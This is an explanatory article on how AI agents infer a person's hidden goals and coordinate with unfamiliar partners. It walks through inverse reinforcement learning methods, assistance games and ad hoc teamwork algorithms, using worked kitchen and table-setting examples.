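# Learning a person's goals and working with an unfamiliar partner in reinforcement learning

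## Unknown goals and unfamiliar partners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Usually, someone has already decided what counts towards the score, and any other participants either behave in a fixed way or have trained with the agent. But an agent that helps a stranger does not know what the person wants or how they will act.

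*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) puts both gaps into one household task. In a simulated apartment, an agent named Bob watches once as a simulated person, Alice, sets a dinner table. Bob then has to help Alice set the table the same way in a different apartment, with the objects in different places, in as few steps as possible. Alice's goal, which Bob is not shown, is a short list of facts about the finished table, such as two plates and one wine glass. The list names kinds of object, so any plate will do, but some people want a water glass where others want a wine glass. *MindZero* (2026) uses a later version of the task, in which the helper has to keep revising its guess about the goal while the person works.

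Bob can fail in two ways. It may misread Alice's goal and bring a water glass she doesn't want. Or it may have her list exactly right and still get in her way, by heading for the cupboard she is already opening or by standing in the doorway with a plate while she tries to get out with another. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other. Alice also makes a new plan at every step based on what she sees, so whatever Bob does can change what she does next.

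### The kitchen as a decision problem

The state of the kitchen is everything about it that affects what happens next, including where the plates and glasses are, which cupboards are open, where Alice and Bob are, and what they are holding. An action is a single move by Alice or Bob, such as opening a cupboard. A policy is a rule, good or bad, for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An example is "Fetch the plates first, then grab any glass."

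The reward function turns Alice's list into numbers. It might give +1 when a missing item lands on the table and −1 when somebody takes a needed item away. Which items count depends on the goal, written θ (the Greek letter theta), which Alice knows and Bob does not. The rewards from one attempt at the task add up to the return. Since chance plays a part in kitchens, the agent aims at the average return over everything that might happen, the expected return. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it for a pair of policies. With π_H for the person's policy and π_A for the assistant's, it is

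J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) ]

where E stands for the average, the sum runs over the time steps t, and R is the reward at that step, given the state s, the two actions and the goal. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a glass that reaches the table at step 5 contributes 0.66, and the same glass at step 10 contributes 0.39, so dawdling costs something. There is a single J for both players. The assistant has no score of its own.

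If Bob could see the whole state and knew θ, and if Alice's policy were fixed and known, Bob would face a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. But Bob sees neither θ nor the inside of a closed cupboard. A decision problem with hidden parts like these is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the agent acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each thing that the hidden part might be. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, give the general rule for updating a belief after each observation. When only the goal is hidden and Bob sees Alice take action a, the rule comes down to

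new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability Bob assigns to goal θ, and π_H(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with that goal would take action a in state s. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bob calculates the product for every possible goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose Bob thinks Alice is equally likely to want a wine glass or a water glass, and then sees her open the cupboard above the sink. If people who want a wine glass open that cupboard first 80 per cent of the time, and people who want a water glass do so 20 per cent of the time, Bob's belief that she wants a wine glass rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But if Alice always opens cupboards from left to right, whatever she is looking for, her action was equally likely under both goals, and Bob's belief should have stayed at 50 per cent.

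The two unknowns are less separate than the two kinds of failure suggest, because what Bob learns about the goal depends on the π_H it plugs into the rule, and π_H is an assumption about how Alice acts. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup for reward. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, but a player may dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. The partner could put this down to taste, but the same behaviour would also fit a player who has not noticed that onions are quicker, or one who is leaving the onions to the partner. Each case calls for a different helpful response, and the partner cannot tell which one it is from a few trips with tomatoes.

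### Best responses and conventions

If Alice's policy were fixed and Bob knew it, Bob's task would at least be well defined. Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistant's policy a best response to a human policy when no other assistant policy gets a higher expected return when paired with that human policy. If Alice always leaves the glasses until last, a best response would probably have Bob fetch them now. Alice's policy can be fixed and still react to Bob, as with the rule "if Bob has the plates, go for the forks."

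A common way to get a partner policy for an agent to respond to is self-play, which means training an agent with copies of itself as partners. Suppose two robots carrying trays meet head-on in a narrow kitchen. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left. Each of these is a convention, one of several equally good ways to act together that works only if both partners follow it. Self-play will settle on one of them, and nothing in the task decides which. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses collision avoidance of this kind to explain cross-play, the score when separately trained agents are paired. A robot that learned to go left in one training run will crash into a robot that learned to go right in another. If each run settles on left or right with equal probability, half of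 these pairings crash, although every robot passes its own copies safely.

The robots could also slow down whenever they meet. That costs time, but it needs no agreement about sides.

### Bringing the coffee and not wanting it

Even if Bob has worked out exactly what Alice wants, he should not want the same thing for himself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. A robot can learn of this desire by watching, but nobody wants a robot that desires coffee. Such a robot would pour itself a cup, and if only one cup was left, it would compete with the person for it.

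Their remedy is to permanently define the robot's objective as reward for the human. As the robot learns, it updates only its estimate of what that reward depends on. In the notation above, the reward for coffee is attached to states in which Alice has the cup, even when Bob is the one acting. Bob then has a reason to make coffee but not to drink it. Bob also has a reason to find out whether Alice takes milk, since a wrong guess lowers her reward, which is Bob's only objective.

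An assistant that copies Alice's actions makes a different mistake from one that copies her desires, but it can be just as useless. In the second apartment, her old route may lead to an empty cupboard. Even in the first, an assistant that copied her exactly would reach for the same plate she is reaching for. Laidlaw and colleagues say an assistant should complement the user's actions rather than predict or replace them. Sometimes the most useful action is one Alice would never need to take herself, such as moving out of her way.

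### What the standard setting takes for granted

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes these difficulties away. For the goal, it assumes that someone has already written a function that gives the agent a number after every action. Such a function is easy to write for a board game. In Alice's kitchen, the function depends on θ, and Alice does not give Bob a score after each action.

The single-agent model also leaves out other people, though less obviously. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that in this model other agents "can only be part of the environment", and that their behaviour is therefore fixed. The agent needs to know how likely each next state is, given the present state and its own action. If Alice follows a fixed policy, we can average over her possible actions and treat the resulting probabilities as a fact about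 the kitchen, like the weight of the plates. The agent can then learn these probabilities by trial and error without representing Alice as a person with a goal. But a partner with a different policy would change the probabilities, so to the agent it would be as if the kitchen had changed.

In self-play, the second player is a copy of the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that this assumes the partner is optimal or similar to the agent. The assumption does little harm in chess. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal policy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, and a weak opponent can only improve it. Cooperative games have no such guarantee. A robot that swerves left plays optimally with a copy of itself, but it will crash into an oncoming partner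 who swerves right.

### Goal known or hidden, partner familiar or new

Dropping either or both of these assumptions leads to a different research problem. The table classifies the main problems. A partner is "familiar" if the agent has, or acts as if it has, a correct model of how the partner acts given the goal. The model may come from training together, or it may simply be assumed.

| | Familiar partner | New partner |
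|---|---|---|
| **Goal known** | Cooperative training by self-play | Ad hoc teamwork; zero-shot coordination |
| **Goal hidden** | Inverse reinforcement learning; assistance games | Helping a stranger, as in the table-setting task |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies two implicit assumptions in this method: the robot only watches, and the person acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. Under these assumptions, the person's policy follows from the reward parameter θ, so θ is the only unknown. The person is familiar in this sense, even if the observer has never met them. The assumptions are reasonable while Alice sets the first table by herself, but they no longer hold once Bob is in the room.

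In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act together under one reward function that only the person knows. The definition doesn't require the partners to be familiar with each other, but the usual solution methods assume a familiar partner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the best pair of policies, which assumes that the two coordinate perfectly before the person learns the goal. They note that a real assistant would also face coordination problems. Laidlaw and colleagues train a best response to a fixed model of the person, so a real user is familiar to the assistant to the extent that the user behaves like the model.

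In the top right cell, everyone knows the task but the team has not practised it together. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but they do not know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises ad hoc teamwork as work towards a common objective, with no earlier chance to coordinate, in which the agent cannot change its teammates' policies. The agent can influence what its teammates do only in ways their policies allow.

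Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem than ad hoc teamwork. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which training method separate designers should agree on if their agents must cooperate the first time they meet, as self-driving cars from different firms must. The designers cannot agree on the resulting policies, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) also rules out recordings of the partner's behaviour and practice with particular groups. The partner is therefore also trained to work with strangers, whereas an ad hoc teammate could be almost anyone competent. Ad hoc teamwork also usually allows time to learn about the partner during the task, which zero-shot coordination does not. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork and Ribeiro and colleagues do not, but they seem to disagree more about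 names than substance.

A second, deeper disagreement is about where assistance belongs in the table. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the framework as helping unknown teammates with known tasks, which would move it to the opposite corner. This is reasonable because "an Alice who wants wine glasses" can describe either the goal or the type of partner Bob has met, and the belief update works the same way in both cases. Keeping the rows separate is still useful in practice, because better coordination makes an agent more effective at doing harm when it is wrong about the goal, but not when it is wrong only about the partner.

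Bob's situation falls in the bottom right cell. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro et al., 2023) divides ad hoc teamwork into identifying the task, identifying the teammates and planning, and a helper in this cell has to do all three at once. The paper addresses this case with an agent that receives no reward signal and cannot see its teammates' actions. But its formal model gives the agent a list of possible tasks and pairs each with one optimal teammate policy, so any belief about the task is also a belief about how the teammates behave. If Alice knows exactly what she wants but lays the table in a roundabout order, her behaviour matches none of these policies.

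## Recovering a person's goal from behaviour, 1998 to 2009

To update his belief in the kitchen, Bob needed π_H, the probability that a person with a given goal takes a given action. The first methods of inverse reinforcement learning did not use such a probability. Later methods introduced a formula for it that researchers still use in 2026.

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir repeat this definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control.

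Copying Alice's actions would fail in the second apartment, but Bob could use a reward learned in the first to plan for the new rooms. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues for learning rewards because they remain a useful starting point when the new problem differs slightly from the old one.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with an easy case, in which the observer knows what the person would do in every state and the person always acts optimally. Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with such behaviour.

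Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in a few lines. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let V be the list of values, where the value of a state is the expected return from there on if the person keeps to the observed policy. The matrix P* holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed actions, and P_a holds the same probabilities for some other action a. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

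V = R + γP*V, and therefore V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The observed actions are optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable next states. So P*V must be at least as large as P_aV in every state, which gives

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The observer knows everything in this condition except R. If R is zero in every state, the left side is zero whatever the matrices contain, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. Any behaviour is optimal for a person who has nothing to gain or lose. A reward of 5 in every state also satisfies the condition, because every possible future is then worth the same.

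Several more sensible rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the agent keeps returning to a state that sends it at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of those three would explain why it returns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with recognising in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer. Researchers later proved which part of the ambiguity no amount of data can remove.

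Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the candidates. They preferred a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, and that is zero in most states. The quantity to maximise is

Σ_s [value of the observed action − value of the next-best action] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the condition above and to a cap on the size of any reward. Without the cap, doubling every reward would double the score. The number λ sets the penalty for handing out rewards in many places. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. But if λ is too large the best score goes to the zero reward again, and Zhu and colleagues calculate the threshold. With λ below it, they tried the method on a 16-by-16 grid. They recovered a reward whose optimal policy agreed with the true one in 94 per cent of the states, in under two seconds.

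The researchers prefer a wide margin, but Alice has no particular reason to share that preference. Someone who slightly prefers wine glasses and someone who can't stand water glasses may set the table identically, and the rule tends to favour the stronger preference. Assuming perfect behaviour causes more difficulty in practice. Zhu and colleagues point out that a person who pursues several subgoals in turn can look inconsistent, because they leave the same spot in different directions at different times. The method is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues cut the record into segments and fit a separate reward to each.

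### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to act well without settling which reward is the true one. They describe each state by a list of k features, written φ(s). For a car, these might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ · φ(s), so the hidden goal θ is now a list of weights. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

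μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

The expected return of the policy is then θ · μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, the two get the same return for every possible θ, so the learner need not know which θ is correct. If they differ by a distance of at most ε, so do the returns, provided that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than one. The algorithm closes the gap in steps:

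1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true weights. A designer can look through the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the learner can draw one at random before each run, using probabilities that bring its average feature totals close to the demonstrator's.

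Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With k = 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated loss ε of a tenth of the largest possible return, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The experiments needed far fewer. In a highway simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the learned policy scored 0.133 on the collision feature, against 0.117 in the demonstration. For a style that kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, the algorithm gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions a weight of 0.009, which is about right for a driver indifferent to collisions. However, there was no true reward to check the results against, and the researchers picked each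 final policy by inspection.

The method assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, but not that they succeed. The learner is guaranteed to do only about as well as the demonstrator, so it will be clumsy if the demonstrator is. Abbeel and Ng also say that the weights the method finds may not be the true ones. Wrong weights hardly matter for a car that replaces its driver, but Bob has to do useful things that Alice is not doing, so he needs to know her goal.

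### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir dropped the search for a single answer. They start with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any behaviour, and update it with Bayes' rule after every action. This is the belief update from the kitchen, applied to rewards, and it needs a formula for how likely an imperfect person is to choose each action. Theirs is now usually written as

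π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′; θ))

Here Q*(s, a; θ) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, for a person with goal θ. The sum runs over all available actions. The person is more likely to choose better actions but can still choose bad ones. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics with the same form, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

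Suppose that a person can step left or right. If they want tea, a step left is worth 2 and a step right is worth 1. If they want coffee, the values are the other way round. The observer begins with a probability of 0.5 for each drink. With β = 1, a tea drinker steps left with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.27. After one step left, the observer's belief in tea is

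(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

and after a second it is 0.88. With β = 5, a single step left already gives 0.99. With β = 0 the person steps left half the time whatever they want, so the belief stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches.

If the person steps left and then right, the belief returns to 0.5. Under Ng and Russell's condition, the first step would have ruled out coffee and the second would have ruled out tea, leaving only rewards that value both directions equally. Tolerating error also requires the observer to get β right. If the person behaves with β = 1 and the observer assumes β = 5, one step left makes the observer 99 per cent sure of tea, although a coffee drinker would take that step 27 per cent of the time.

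β can be read as a measure of sloppiness, but it need not be, because economists reached the same kind of formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option. In their version, part of what makes an option best is invisible to the researcher and varies from one occasion to the next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' approach with inverse reinforcement learning. A coffee drinker who steps left may have slipped, or may have seen that the floor on the right was wet. The probabilities can be identical in the two cases, but a helper should correct only the slip.

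With more than two candidates, the choice of prior matters. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, and for planning problems one that favours low rewards in most states and high rewards in a few. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. If the person's policy is optimal and completely known, the older method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which puts most of its weight near zero, so the penalty λ in effect acts as a prior on rewards.

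Nobody can list every reward function, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward and works out how well the new reward explains the behaviour. It then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. To act, the learner can average the rewards it has visited and plan for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

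They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. Neither demonstrator was built to choose actions by the Boltzmann formula, so the method appears to tolerate some error in its model of the demonstrator, at least when the demonstrator is simulated.

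Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and follows a policy that does not change with time or with what happened earlier. Their model therefore excludes a person who is still learning about the environment, as well as one who acts differently in order to teach the observer, a case that assistance games cover.

### Probabilities for whole paths

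Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching and removed a loose end. Many different mixtures of policies can reproduce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer any of them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. The measure of noncommitment is entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. When actions have predictable results, the distribution is

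P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) adds up the features along the path and Z(θ) is the total of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. The model therefore assumes a person who is drawn to good paths as wholes. For environments with an element of chance, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

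To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess and works backwards from the possible end points, computing for each state the summed exponentiated reward of all the paths onwards from it. These sums give the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass from the starting point then predicts how often the person would visit each state, and hence how much of each feature they would collect. The update to the weights is simply

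observed feature totals − predicted feature totals

If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. When actions have predictable results, the measure of fit has a single peak, so the starting guess doesn't matter.

Maximum entropy differs from the action-by-action formula when routes branch. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch of road, the driver in Ramachandran and Amir's model picks each first stretch with a probability of 50 per cent. The separate route therefore gets 50 per cent, and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third. On the way back, the driver meets the junctions in a different order, so the action-by-action model gives the same three routes different probabilities.

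Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips, then used them to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

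| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences are statistically significant, but replacing the fastest route with any learned reward improved predictions more than replacing the action-by-action model with maximum entropy did. Even the best model missed a substantial part of almost half the trips.

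A small extension turns the route model into a detector of goals. Once the weights are known, the unknown is where the driver is heading. For a driver who started at A and has reached B, the probability of a destination is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by

Σ exp(θ · f) over paths from B to the destination / Σ exp(θ · f) over paths from A to the destination

The ratio is small if the trip so far has been a poor route to that destination. In one example with five possible destinations, a driver heads west. This makes the three in the east very unlikely, and the choice between the other two depends mostly on the prior.

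### People's own guesses about goals

Cognitive scientists were using much the same mathematics to study how people infer each other's goals. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), proposed that an observer imagines how a roughly rational person would plan for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find the goal that best explains what the person did. Their model, which they called inverse planning, again treats the other person as Boltzmann-rational, with β as a parameter to fit.

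Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked locations. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each location was to be the dot's goal. Obstacles made some movements more informative than others. A detour around a wall gives little evidence about the goal if every possible goal lies behind the wall, but going past a gap that leads straight to one goal is evidence against that goal. The model's probabilities followed the participants' ratings closely.

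The match suggests that observers expect others to act roughly rationally and revise their guesses about goals much as Bayes' rule would. But the experimenters drew the dots' paths, so there was no real goal for observers to get right. The match therefore does not show that real people choose their actions by the Boltzmann formula, and an assistant needs that to be true of the person it is watching.

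### The same formulas in 2025 and 2026

These methods have changed more in scale than in their assumptions. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study had about 13,000 trips before filtering, and they believed it was the largest inverse reinforcement learning problem of its time. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies maximum entropy and feature matching to payment fraud, treating the fraudster as the expert.

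The Bayesian method was slower to scale, because it had to keep solving the planning problem for new candidate rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. A neural network learns a probability distribution over the values Q* of the actions, and a single subtraction then gives the reward:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

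where s′ is the next state. Theirs is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw screen images, in two Atari games. It also keeps track of its own uncertainty, so a learner can ask for the next demonstration from the starting point where it would be most informative. The formula for the demonstrator is still the one from 2007. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) takes over the same formula for data that mixes several experts, and uses maximum entropy as the method to beat.

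Other recent work keeps the formula but changes how β is set. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs, usually with one fixed β for all the choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β with how reliable each choice is likely to be, so that a judgement open to a known bias counts for less. In the tea example, this would mean using a β near zero for a step taken in the dark.

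Lowering β does not help when the person's errors follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration. To handle a person who is still learning, it adds the assumption that their reward estimates approach the truth over time. In an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, Alice might open three wrong cupboards before she finds the glasses. An observer who assumed she already knew the kitchen would take each cupboard she opened as evidence of what she wanted.

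## Joining a team without rehearsal, 2005 onward

An agent that joins a pick-up soccer match already knows that it and its teammates share the goal of scoring. It does not know which teammates tend to pass, dribble or hang back, and it can only find out during the match.

Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied this problem in robot soccer. Earlier methods for coordinating robots assumed that the same people had developed the whole team. Bowling and McCracken added a single agent to a team of independent players, each with its own skills and strategies. Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, explain that this agent had a different playbook from its teammates. It predicted which roles the others would take and rated each play over a large number of games, which is slow for an agent that may stay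 for only one match.

In 2010 Stone and colleagues made the problem a challenge for the whole field, and proposed a way to compare two agents as newcomers:

1. Draw a task, such as a match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team from a pool of possible teammates, accepting only teams that can reach a minimum score.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first agent in the vacant place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.
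5. Repeat many times and compare the totals.

Both agents take the same places in the same teams, so a lasting difference between their totals must come from the agents themselves. However, the result applies only to that pool of teammates, because an agent that does well among cautious players may do badly among players who never pass.

RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, has held drop-in matches, in which robots play alongside unfamiliar teammates. Over three years, 30 organisations submitted 56 entries, and the matches totalled 510 minutes of play.

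Stone and colleagues compare a good newcomer to someone with a toolbox. The newcomer needs a tool for each class of teammate and a way to tell which class it has met.

### Recognising a type and responding to it

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turn this idea into a general method. A type, in their sense, is a complete rule for how a teammate chooses actions, given everything that has happened so far. The designer supplies the agent with a list of types, and the agent then works as follows:

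1. Give each type a starting probability.
2. After each action by the teammate, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as Bob did with Alice's possible goals.
3. For each action of its own, calculate the expected return, averaged over the types and over what each type might do next.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

The quantity in the third step is

value of own action a = Σ_m b(m) Σ_c π_m(c | h) × Q(s, a, c)

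where b(m) is the agent's belief in type m, and π_m(c | h) is the probability that this type takes action c after the history h. Q(s, a, c) is the expected return once both have acted in state s, including rewards that come later. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the method Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. The economist John Harsanyi brought types into game theory, and Richard Bellman's equation accounts for the later rewards.

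Suppose Bob is tidying a kitchen with a stranger. In each round there are two items to fetch. The team earns one point if the two of them go for different items, and nothing if they go for the same one. Bob's list has two types. Type A takes the item nearest to itself 90 per cent of the time, and type B does so 30 per cent of the time. Bob starts with even odds and sees the stranger take the nearest item three times running. The belief in A is now

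0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³) = 0.729 / 0.756 = 0.96

Bob therefore expects the stranger to take the nearest item next time with probability 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.88. Going for the other item is worth 0.88 points on average, and going for the same one is worth 0.12.

For HBA, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rely on a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If the players' types stay fixed and the agent gives some probability to the true ones, its predictions eventually become correct. HBA does not require the teammates to be rational or to reason about Bob in the same way. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy decided against having all the players settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone, because they thought it assumed too much about strangers.

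In a foraging game, HBA solved its task with a wider range of teammates, and more efficiently, than three learning algorithms that started without types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also let visitors to a science exhibition play against it. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better by cooperating, HBA led the visitors to cooperate. It also won at Rock-Paper-Scissors significantly more often than they did, helped by a version of the belief update that quickly detects changes in a player's behaviour.

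A type can depend on the history, so it can also describe a teammate who learns, and the best response to such a teammate may be to teach. Stone and colleagues describe a problem in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed gambling machine and share the winnings. The teacher knows each arm's average payout. The learner cannot pull the best arm and always picks whichever of the other two has paid more so far.

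Suppose the three arms give average rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and bad luck has led the learner to keep pulling the worst. If the teacher pulls the middle arm once instead of the best one, the team loses 0.4 on average. If that demonstration permanently switches the learner to the middle arm, the team gains an average of 0.1 on each of the learner's remaining turns, so it gains more than it loses if the learner has at least five turns left.

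### A stranger who fits neither type

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply when the true type is missing from the list. Suppose the stranger in the kitchen takes the nearest item 60 per cent of the time. Before Bob has seen anything, he gives A and B equal weight and predicts that the stranger will take the nearest item with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which happens to be right. Bob goes for the other item and earns 0.6 points a round on average.

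Each time the stranger takes the nearest item, Bob multiplies the odds on A by 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3). Each time the stranger does anything else, he divides them by 7 (0.7 divided by 0.1). After 20 typical moves, 12 to the nearest item and 8 elsewhere, Bob's belief in B is 92 per cent. After 50 it is 99.7 per cent. Bob now expects the stranger to leave the nearest item alone, so he heads for it and earns 0.4 points a round, less than he earned before learning anything about the stranger.

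Bayes' rule has worked correctly. It compares the types with each other on the assumption that one of them is right. Neither fits this stranger well, but over a long run B fits slightly better than A, so Bob becomes sure of B and loses the mixture that predicted the stranger perfectly.

A type that rules an action out altogether causes a more abrupt failure. If the teammate takes that action even once, the type's probability drops to zero and can never recover, however well it predicted everything else. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, use a milder rule in their algorithm PLASTIC:

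new b(m) ∝ old b(m) × (1 − η × (1 − P(action | m)))

The constant η, at most 0.5, limits how much any one action can reduce a type's weight. With η = 0.1, even an action that had zero probability under a type reduces that type's weight by only a tenth before rescaling. In the kitchen, the same 20 moves leave Bob's belief in A at 56 per cent, and Bob predicts that the stranger will take the nearest item 64 per cent of the time, close to the true rate.

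The milder rule mainly delays Bob's near-certainty. After 500 such moves he would again be almost certain, but this time of type A. Barrett and colleagues state that their rule converges on the true model if the agent has it. This is correct for teammates whose actions are fully predictable, but it can fail for teammates who act partly at random. If we add a third type that takes the nearest item 60 per cent of the time, as this stranger does, its average loss (the average of 1 − P in the formula) is 0.48. Type A's is 0.42, so type A gains weight over the true model.

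Another approach is to test whether each type could have produced the observed behaviour at all. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) presents a statistical test for this that an agent can run during the interaction. In the kitchen, a simple count would be enough. A real type B should take the nearest item about 15 times in 50, and would take it 30 or more times in only about one in 100,000 such runs. A count of 30 is even less likely from type A, which should reach about 45. Bob could then reject both types, although the test would not provide a better one.

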